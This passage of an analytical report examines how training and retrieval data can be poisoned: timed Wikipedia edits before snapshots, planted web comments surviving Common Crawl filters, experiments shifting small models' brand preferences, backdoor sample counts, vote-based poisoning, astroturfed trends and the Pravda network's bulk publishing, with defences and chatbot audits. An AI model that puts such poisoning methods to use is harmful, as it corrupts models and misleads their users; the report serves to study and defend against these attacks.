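Small Wikipedias were more vulnerable mainly because their snapshots were easier to time, rather than because they have fewer editors to catch bad edits. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so predictions of when an article will be copied have less room for error. It also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Some larger Wikipedias, such as Spanish and Italian, were about as vulnerable as English.

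The low estimates are the least reliable. In a Wikipedia with few edits, it is hard to establish when each article was copied, and the researchers' cautious method gives low estimates when the timing is uncertain. Such Wikipedias, including the Slovak and Slovenian ones they cite, may therefore be easier to poison than estimated. The researchers also couldn't get the Chinese snapshots for the dates they studied, which is an unfortunate gap for intelligence work.

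### Two defences and what they leave

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a particular page will be copied. If copying takes 24 hours and editors catch a bad edit after 2.5 hours on average, the edit is live for 2.5/24 of the period, so the share of articles protected is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90 percent.

The 10 percent left exposed isn't directly comparable to the 6.5 percent estimated with no defence, because 6.5 percent is a deliberately low estimate and an attacker with perfect timing would do far better. Still, random order would help much less against an attacker whose predictions are already poor. It would also be weaker against someone who uses many accounts to keep putting the false sentence back.

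On small Wikipedias, too, copying would have to be slower for its order to matter. Wikimedia took 51 minutes to export the full history of Persian Wikipedia in a 2025 test of a new export system, according to *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. If copying live pages took the same time, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours could span the whole run.

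The other defence is to hold the snapshot for a day before publishing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. The delay would therefore cut the share of bad edits that get through from about half to a tenth. Only trusted editors' corrections should be applied, because otherwise an attacker could use the extra day to delete accurate material.

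Holding the snapshot is the better defence because it works even if the attacker knows exactly when each page will be copied. A day's delay hardly matters for a training corpus, although it might for a retrieval store that analysts use to follow a crisis. But neither defence stops a false edit that editors don't recognise as false. Carlini and colleagues also point out that bad edits take longer to catch in some articles than in others, so an attacker could target those articles.

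### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the attack, who acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed much of its procedure, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, it decided to publish exports from a new system, mark the old full-content files as deprecated and stop making mid-month copies. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) gives greater stability as the reason to prefer the new files and doesn't mention poisoning.

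The new system doesn't go through the live site page by page. Edits flow into a central store, typically with a delay of about an hour, according to a design described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. From this, Wikimedia maintains a table with the current version of every page, which it updates daily, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) records. The export of current pages reads that table on the 1st of the month.

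If the export works from one fixed version of the table, it contains what each page said when Wikimedia last updated the table, regardless of when a program reaches the article. That would make the 2022 predictions useless, but it might also give every article nearly the same deadline, and a regular daily update could be easy to predict. Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether timed edits can get into the new exports.

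In the new system, Wikimedia compares its store with Wikipedia's database every day and every month to find revisions that are missing or don't match. A false edit that the system has recorded correctly would pass this check. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the SHA-256 hashes that come with the new files, but these don't protect against a false edit made before the export. None of these documents describes copying in random order or delaying a snapshot so that editors can correct it.

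The old method is also still in use. When users asked about a popular file containing the current text of articles, a Wikimedia engineer said there was no plan to remove it from the old system. Anyone who trains on that file may still be exposed in the way Carlini and colleagues described, though Wikimedia has moved the old system to new infrastructure, which could have changed the timings. Monthly copying gives an attacker fewer chances, but a false edit that gets in stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

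Users can now do some of the filtering that Wikimedia doesn't. The full-history export contains the successive versions of each page and their dates, so an agency could create its own waiting period by choosing, for each article, the latest version that had stood for at least a day. The dataset that Wikimedia Enterprise updated in May 2026 also includes a "revert risk" score for each article's version, which is a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo it. The score would probably help more with crude vandalism than with a well-written false claim about a harbour.

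### What an intelligence collector copies on a schedule

No intelligence service has published its collection schedule, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that do similar work. Wikimedia Enterprise reports that Arbiter, a tool for analysing claims on social media, periodically downloads all of English Wikipedia for retrieval, searching it to check those claims. It also reports that Reef Media, an anti-misinformation company, downloads full snapshots both to verify claims and to train models.

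An intelligence service has good reason to do the same, since Wikipedia is convenient for matching the names of people, places and military units across languages. It might also collect Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts, which the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* offers in bulk. Common Crawl is another likely source, and Carlini and colleagues think its regular crawls may have a similar weakness. A service that copies none of these sources probably still uses models whose developers copied some of them. Wikimedia Enterprise writes that Wikipedia is in nearly every open training corpus.

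Services presumably also revisit news sites and government pages on a timetable, but frontrunning matters less there because the owners decide what stays up. Timing helps only on pages that outsiders can edit and others will soon correct. A service that makes its own copies at irregular, unannounced times would be harder to frontrun than one that relies on Wikimedia's public schedule.

A service should worry most about pages in small languages with few editors. Many people may watch the English article on a major naval base, but almost no one may watch the version in a regional language, so a false sentence there may last until the next snapshot even if nobody timed the edit. Researchers at UTS, a university in Sydney, are examining whether floods of misinformation or vandalism could overwhelm Wikipedia's editors, particularly outside the English edition.

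Models also depend more on Wikipedia in these languages. Google's multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Newer models draw on far more of the web, but in some languages there is little else online. If a service needs a tool to translate or sort posts from one border region, a few altered articles may make up a noticeable share of the model's training text about the local harbour.

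If an analyst at the service later doubts the sentence about the fisheries agency, they can still check Wikipedia's public edit history to see which account added it, when, and how soon someone removed it. Social media platforms rarely give outsiders a comparable record.

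## Does text posted by fake accounts and in comment sections reach training data?

The man at the harbour can comment under a local news story or post from a dozen social media accounts instead of setting up his own website or timing a Wikipedia edit. Posting is nearly free, but he has little control over whether his text reaches training data. He can't make a crawler visit the page, stop software from dropping his comment when it converts the page to plain text, or stop a filter from discarding the whole page.

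Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would get through all of this. Their method, HalfLife, divides the route into three stages and multiplies the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to comments that got through the stage before.

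### How many comments get through

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with a question and answer averaging 37.5 words, then ran a program that strips out menus and other clutter. The planted text survived in 71.9 percent of cases.

Next came the filters used for Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8 percent of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4 percent of those because it accepts only English, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the remainder. Together the filters let through about 5.5 percent. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the figures for the stages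 multiply to 0.13.)

To estimate how many comments an attacker would need to post, Graf and colleagues used a target from earlier work on backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but the number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its corpus. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, getting 250 planted pages into a corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts.

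That number assumes that the attacker picks crawled pages at random, and about 97 percent of those have no comments. Someone who posted only on pages that take comments would succeed about 4 percent of the time (0.719 × 0.055) and would need some 6,300 comments. But many of these pages require an account. In a separate count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems accepted posts without one. The attacker also can't know which pages the next crawl will visit.

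A bigger uncertainty is whether websites would publish the comments and leave them up. To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment system in their sample. Live sites often have spam filters and moderators, and all 6,300 comments would have to get past them.

The target of 250 also fits comments poorly. The documents Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. A comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens long, and the comments Graf and colleagues tested were fluent. It would take 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the corpus, and nobody has shown that 250 comments would create a backdoor.

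Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than the 0.067 percent of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia. But to reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to comment on every crawled page that allows comments, and each comment would add a few dozen words to a page somebody else wrote.

For intelligence work, 0.13 percent is probably too low. A service training a model on Arabic or Korean pages wouldn't use an English filter. Without that filter, all else equal, about 10 percent of comments would get through instead of 4. This is a rough guess because the quality filter is also designed for English. A service that wants to know the mood in a port town may also collect comments on purpose, and then hardly any of these losses would apply.

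### Why filters miss a false comment

The filters apply to whole pages, so a comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it. Filtering kept 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the same comment under two different articles still leaves two different pages.

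The researchers also asked a language model to improve the comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived. This barely helped, because the wording didn't determine which comments survived. One comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, but it was on a page about education and jobs whose quality score was about 300 times the minimum. The filter measures whether a page resembles good writing, not whether its claims are true. Treating comments separately from the rest of the page would help.

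A buyer can place an advert on thousands of websites through an automated exchange without asking their owners, but Common Crawl doesn't save most of these adverts. They load only after a reader's browser runs a script that starts an auction for the space. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so it stores an empty slot. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text adverts.

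They then visited 10,000 pages with a browser that runs scripts. About three quarters of the slots filled with a frame, a separate document inside the page whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but all of it was either Google's automatic suggestions or stray code. The test left out sponsored articles, which publishers add to their pages themselves and which would presumably survive like any other article.

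Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test the effect on planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase about 300 poisoned pages for each of four attacks. Gibberish survived on 1.2 percent of the pages, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived on 1 percent. Triggers for harmful answers survived on 6.7 percent, but the answers survived on 70 percent. Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3 percent.

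Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so it destroys a backdoor that depends on an exact string but can leave a false claim intact. If a commenter writes that the three grey ships belong to a fisheries agency, the paraphrased version will probably still include that claim.

### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested the effect on models by pretraining small language models on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with planted text. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the same company in the pair. They used 40 of each 60 in training, at poison rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent of tokens, and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the chosen company with the probability it gave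 to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent.

The table gives the change in that score, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained on clean data. A base model has had only pretraining. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a base model to answer requests, and the data used for it in this experiment contained no planted text.

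| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

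The effect is clear in the base models. At the lowest poison rate, it also grows with model size. However, the larger models were trained on more text, so at the same poison rate the largest model's training data contained twenty times as many planted tokens as the smallest's. The growth therefore doesn't show that larger models are easier to influence.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the two largest models, leaving shifts of about 1 to 3 points. Some of the remaining shift may be noise, because the tuned models trained on clean data differed from one another by up to 5 points.

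These results come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment at the highest poison rate with plain text that looked more like an ordinary comment. The base models again shifted by 17 to 20 points. After instruction tuning, the two largest models showed no effect, with shifts of +0.1 and −0.3 points.

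This result is fairly reassuring for an agency's chatbot, which has normally had instruction tuning. It is less reassuring for a tool that sorts or labels posts, because developers may build it directly on a base model. The experiment also didn't test whether later fine-tuning on related material could bring the preference back.

Reaching even a low poison rate would also take many comments. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a rate of 0.001 percent is 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 comments that have survived filtering. If 4 percent survive, an attacker would have to post 5 million. Far fewer might be enough if the absolute number matters more than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Graf and colleagues' experiment can't show which matters more because the number and the rate rose together.

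All three pairs are also famous companies, and the web contains a great deal of other text about them. The harbour is harder to judge, because a few dozen comments could be a large share of the text about it, but a model may learn little from so few short texts. An experiment on an obscure subject would be more useful to intelligence services than another one on carmakers, and it should use larger models. Even the Llama model that Chinese military researchers adapted for OSINT has ten times as many parameters as the largest model in this experiment.

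### How social media posts become training data

Social media posts often reach training data by a different route from comments on ordinary websites, because the large platforms restrict crawlers and sell access instead. Reddit is the best-documented case. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that Google was reportedly paying $60 million a year for access to Reddit's data interface. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* describes the data as real-time, structured content that Google can display and train on. OpenAI's licence also allows training, according to Quartz (2026).

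Reddit blocks most automated crawlers, requires AI companies to buy licences and has sued Anthropic, according to CJR, a journalism review. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the company planned to test showing its content only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it. But Reddit announced no new data licences with its results in summer 2026, and its shares fell 21 percent, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026).

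Posts licensed from Reddit aren't necessarily written by independent people. CJR reports that brands have flooded some threads with AI-generated posts to improve their own visibility. Licensing may even help a poisoner, because the buyer receives the post directly and doesn't depend on a crawler visiting the page. How much buyers then filter out is not public, so there is no figure for licensed posts equivalent to the 0.13 percent.

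Google also says that the agreement does not change its use of Reddit pages that anyone can crawl. A developer can therefore get the same post both through an agreement and by crawling, and may train on it twice if it doesn't match the copies.

An intelligence service without a licence can buy posts from a commercial supplier or collect them through its own accounts. If Reddit closed its site to visitors, both would be harder, and the service would have less choice about how the posts are selected. The posts would still include those from fake accounts, unless the platform or the supplier had removed those accounts.

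### Repetition, votes and hashtags

A post that appears a hundred times in a corpus counts a hundred times in the training error, so repetition works as a weight.

Suppose a service trains a model to gauge how people in the harbour town feel about the navy, using 1,000 genuine posts, of which 300 are friendly. If one operator adds 500 friendly posts through coordinated inauthentic accounts, which pose as independent people, the friendly share rises from 30 to 53 percent, and fact-checking wouldn't remove the added posts.

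Likes and upvotes can have a similar effect if a developer uses them to choose or weight posts. Google says Reddit's data includes "enhanced signals" that help it understand the content, but doesn't list them. If they include votes, fake accounts could influence the selection of posts without writing any.

Votes can also serve directly as training labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes on their answers. In the study, one ordinary user could insert invented facts and false financial news by getting the model to produce the false answer some of the time and upvoting it when it did. Training on those votes changed the model's behaviour for everyone. Outsiders can't vote on answers in an agency's internal tool, so this attack doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that training on votes can change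 the facts a model gives as well as its tone.

A developer who can't afford to have people read and label a million posts might use hashtags as labels instead, treating a party's slogan as a sign that the author supports that party. A poisoner usually controls a post but not its label, but when the label comes from a hashtag, the poisoner can write both.

### Manufactured trends in Turkey

The best measurements of this kind of manipulation come from Twitter. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) investigated Twitter's trending topics, the words and phrases that its software classified as suddenly popular. It found that operators used thousands of accounts to post a chosen phrase at almost the same moment, then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter's software counted the posts without checking whether they still existed. In 71 percent of the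 cases with exact timings, the operators had deleted all the posts before the phrase reached the trending list.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the researchers found more than 19,000 phrases promoted in this way by over 108,000 accounts. In the summer of 2019, these phrases made up 47 percent of the top five trends in Turkey on an average day, and about 20 percent of the top ten worldwide. The operators sold the service to betting websites, religious cults and political parties, and sometimes used the same accounts for rival parties. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that the attacks were still going on years later.

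The contents of a training corpus would depend on when someone collected it. Elmas and colleagues used a public archive of 1 percent of all tweets, recorded live, so it kept deleted posts along with notices of their deletion. A model trained on such an archive would learn from posts visible for only a few minutes, much like a Wikipedia edit caught in a snapshot. Someone who collected the same topic a week later would get only posts from people who joined in after it trended, and these would look like a spontaneous movement.

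In September 2018, operators used this method to promote a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which then drew a large public reaction, much of it critical. Elmas and colleagues found that researchers had attributed the hashtag to the public in four academic publications, unaware that bots had started it. No machine-learning model was involved, but a service that trained one on the same posts would build the same error into it. A service that uses trending topics to decide what to collect would also let the operators choose part of its corpus.

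The deleted posts would also have been poor labels, because many of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the operators had obtained. Of 104 accounts that had publicly used opposition slogans, 43 had also posted and then deleted a hashtag professing love for President Erdoğan. A model that inferred political views from hashtags would have learned the wrong views for these people.

The location tags were also unreliable. Posts connected with the manipulated trends were a quarter of the total but had 78 percent of the location tags. Accounts tagged in several places would have had to travel an average of 24,582 kilometres in a week. Location tags are valuable in open-source intelligence because they connect a post with a specific place, such as a harbour or a barracks. These operators faked them in bulk, probably to make a topic look popular nationwide.

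### What deduplication and bot detection remove

Removing exact copies would have eliminated hardly any of these posts. The researchers labelled 5,701 of them by hand, and 5,538 had different text. The operators had filled them with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which got them past Twitter's spam filter. A quality filter for training data would probably reject that text. Looser matching, which also catches near-copies, works better against posts built from one template.

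Language models have weakened both defences, because an operator can now cheaply generate thousands of fluent posts that make the same point in different words. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on misuse, cites an experiment that produced 100,000 hateful tweets for $10.

Bot detection is based on the account rather than the text. Botometer, a widely used Twitter tool, was trained on accounts that people had labelled as human or automated. *Social Bots* (2023) reports that such classifiers do poorly on accounts unlike the ones they were trained on. It also explains that coordinated accounts often look normal individually, so finding them means comparing many accounts and grouping those that behave too much alike. A service that buys posts by keyword may not have enough of each account's history to do this.

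It is also hard to know how well any bot detector works. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) points out that outsiders don't know which accounts are really bots, and that platforms keep their own removal systems secret. Researchers still often use detectors to clean data before studying it. An agency that filters its corpus this way could remove the clumsy bots but leave many convincing ones, and might then trust the corpus more than it should.

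Accounts with real owners are a particular problem because dropping them would discard genuine posts, while keeping them lets in whatever the operator posts. Elmas and colleagues sampled 1,031 accounts in the Turkish network and found that 486 had original, human-looking posts and conversations. Twitter's removals were only partly effective, since more than half of the 108,000 accounts were still on the platform in July 2020.

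### Accounts run by AI

Hanhijärvi (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, and lists inauthentic accounts among China's regular methods. *LLM Harms* describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write propaganda and got past leading bot detectors.

The most ambitious publicly known plans are in 399 leaked pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with reported ties to Chinese intelligence. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes a system that collects data from social platforms, builds psychological profiles and uses DeepSeek's model to run realistic personas tailored to individual targets. Two Vanderbilt University researchers who studied the documents believe the system was already operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied everything. The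 system's reported aim was to persuade people, and the article doesn't mention influencing training data.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect such personas to work in swarms that coordinate with little human supervision. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm with varied slang, pictures and posting times would be harder to find. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that fully autonomous swarms were still mainly experimental as of October 2026. It adds that tools for detecting coordinated accounts may be less effective in African languages, because there is less data for building and testing the tools. Many intelligence services need models for languages with the same shortage of data.

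Posts from fake accounts could still matter for training even if they fail to persuade people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose posts in 2016 reached a narrow audience (1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of them) and had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A crawler that ignores popularity would have collected the posts anyway. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that a model may absorb more of this material than a person would, because people lose interest in repetitive or obviously invented text.

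No public study seems to have traced posts from a network of fake accounts into a training corpus and then measured their effect on a model. For such a study, researchers would need a list of the accounts, access to the corpus, and a comparable model trained without the posts. Platforms usually have the list and AI companies have the corpus, but neither has much reason to publish. An intelligence service that kept its own training data could run the experiment by removing posts from accounts that a platform later exposed and training a second model on the rest.

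The nearest public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive tweets. It isn't clear how much of this behavior came from changes to the model and how much from Tay repeating what people had told it. The users also acted openly, while a covert operator would try to avoid such quick detection.

Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms can contaminate training data and that this threat "is not theoretical". But their evidence is the Pravda network, which publishes on hundreds of websites that its operators control and doesn't depend on fake accounts or other people's comment sections.

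## Has state propaganda entered training data, and has it changed what models say?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites copy from Telegram channels, Russian state media and officials, often using machine translation, and produce no reporting of their own. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, counts about 150 sites, including NATO.News-Pravda.com and Kherson-News.ru. The network is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site.

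Estimates of the Pravda network's output vary. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year, and thought this was too low because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. *Link by link* (2025), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, gives a total of 5.8 million articles since 2014. *The Pravda Network*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives 3.7 million. These totals probably cover different sites and dates.

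Few people read the Pravda network's content directly. NewsGuard reports that Pravda-en.com, one of its English sites, averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The American Sunlight Project concluded from this mismatch that the network was probably aimed at machines. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk in the hope that large language models will learn or retrieve it. Some other evidence supports this reading. Viginum found that the operators work to raise their pages in search results. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a Russian audience that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard doesn't show that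 he runs it or speaks for those who do.

The inference is plausible but not certain. Automated copying is cheap, so the operators could keep publishing even with no readers and no plan to influence AI models. They may also want to impress whoever pays them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

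### Links from Wikipedia and news sites

Some of the Pravda network's material reaches people, and probably models, through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. The Bashkir and Tatar editions, in two minority languages of Russia, had 28 and 25.

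DFRLab suggests that someone placed the links strategically, but its counts can't show who added them or why. Many of the Russian pages were biographies or articles on local politics, and the Ukrainian ones included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which do little to serve Moscow's interests. The links most often led to crimea-news.com, the network's earliest site, which many editors probably mistook for an ordinary regional newspaper.

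When a Wikipedia footnote links to an article, a snapshot of Wikipedia contains the sentence an editor wrote from the article, but not the article itself. If that sentence is false, the link may make it less likely to be corrected, because it looks well sourced.

News sites and blogs have used the network in the same way. ISD found 919 outside websites that linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Writers treated the Pravda article as credible on 81 percent of those pages, including pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that refutes a Pravda article can raise that article's ranking by linking to it. A developer who blocked every Pravda address would still collect whatever these other sites had repeated.

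### What the crawlers collected

Discussions of the network often treat three separate claims as one claim: that crawlers collected its pages, that developers trained models on them, and that this training changed the models' answers. There is good evidence for the first. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for articles from the main English-language Pravda site and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

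The operators' site has a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easier for a crawler to find. Any website that wants search traffic might have one, so it is weak evidence of intent. DFRLab thinks the crawler also began rating the site as more valuable in late 2024. Even so, the site was publishing new pages much faster than Common Crawl was saving them.

Each monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion items, so the 40,000 articles would make up only 0.002 percent of a release even if it included all of them. DFRLab writes that this concentration will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, since nobody has measured how many of the articles survive filtering or how they affect a model. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but that was about creating a backdoor, not changing a model's account of a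 war.

Chinese-linked material was less successful at entering training data because of how its publishers built their websites. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Many of these sites load their articles with JavaScript after a browser opens the page, so Common Crawl saved only the empty page. DFRLab found no article text in any of the copies it checked. The operators could make the text available to Common Crawl by changing the site template.

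### What a model could recite

To test whether Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, on particular articles, DFRLab gave the model each article's opening sentence and checked whether it produced the rest. DFRLab used the base version because instruction tuning can hide what a model has memorised.

The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. The Glassbridge sites carried such press releases as plain text, which the crawler could read.

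This is strong evidence that Meta trained on the text of both, since a model would not reproduce a whole article by chance. It doesn't show where Meta got them. The press release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the Glassbridge copies may have made no difference. A model that can recite an article also may not repeat its claims as fact when someone asks about Ukrainian laboratories, and DFRLab didn't test whether this one would.

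DFRLab also tested articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or Meta could have trained on them without the model memorising them, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

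The test couldn't establish anything about Pravda itself, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab chose an old model because few developers release base models of that size. So public evidence shows that Common Crawl contains tens of thousands of Pravda pages, but not that any particular model learned from them.

### Two chatbot audits

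The best-known evidence about chatbots' answers comes from audits, and the two main audits seem to disagree. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 5 percent in a test the next month.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | 13 English prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda articles |
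| Times each chatbot got each prompt | Once | 8 (four times each from Manchester and Bern) |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the false claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the false claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

Much of the gap probably comes from NewsGuard's design, because its 33 percent combines all three kinds of prompt. A leading prompt assumed that the false story was true and asked for details. A malicious prompt tried to get the chatbot to write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards, and a chatbot can obey such a prompt without having learned the story beforehand. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and coding rules.

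The shares of answers with Pravda links are much closer, at 12 and 8 percent. So the audits differ more in what chatbots did with the network's pages than in how often they found them. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

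NewsGuard's audit also ties only a minority of the false answers to the Pravda network. About 151 of the 450 answers it tested repeated a false story, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. Two of the chatbots gave no sources, so a few more answers may have drawn on the network. NewsGuard writes that 3.6 million of the network's articles are now part of what Western AI systems produce, but its audit found chatbots citing only 92 articles.

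Alyukov and colleagues' result is not very precise either. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so the 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent answers would. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and Gemini gave false answers most often, at 13.5 percent. The study used only 13 prompts, so a different set could have changed the overall figure considerably.

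Both audits mainly tested retrieval. One chatbot that NewsGuard tested cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. No developer would have had time to train a model on that article and release it, so the chatbot must have found it through a search. To test what the models had learned, the audits would have had to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the network's pages entered the archives, but neither did.

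Later audits haven't settled the question. ISD mentions its own study, in which popular models rarely cited Pravda links. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit by Demos, a British think tank. It covered a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Demos put 50 claims from the foundation's articles to five models in English, French and German.

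The models endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 percent of answers. In another 30.9 percent, they discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. The claims were crude, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The models also cited the foundation's articles, so the test again at least partly measured retrieval.

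OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model that was available only to developers, and Mistral said that its finished product has safeguards that the raw model lacks. These objections are fair for judging what the public sees. But an agency building its own tool may well start from a raw model, in which case Demos's test is more informative than a test of a consumer chatbot.

### Data voids

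Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, topics on which reliable material is scarce. All 34 links to these sites in their test came from narrow prompts, such as questions about a particular laboratory in Armenia, and none came from the three prompts on widely debunked claims. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links for all kinds of prompts, so they attribute the pattern to missing information rather than manipulation.

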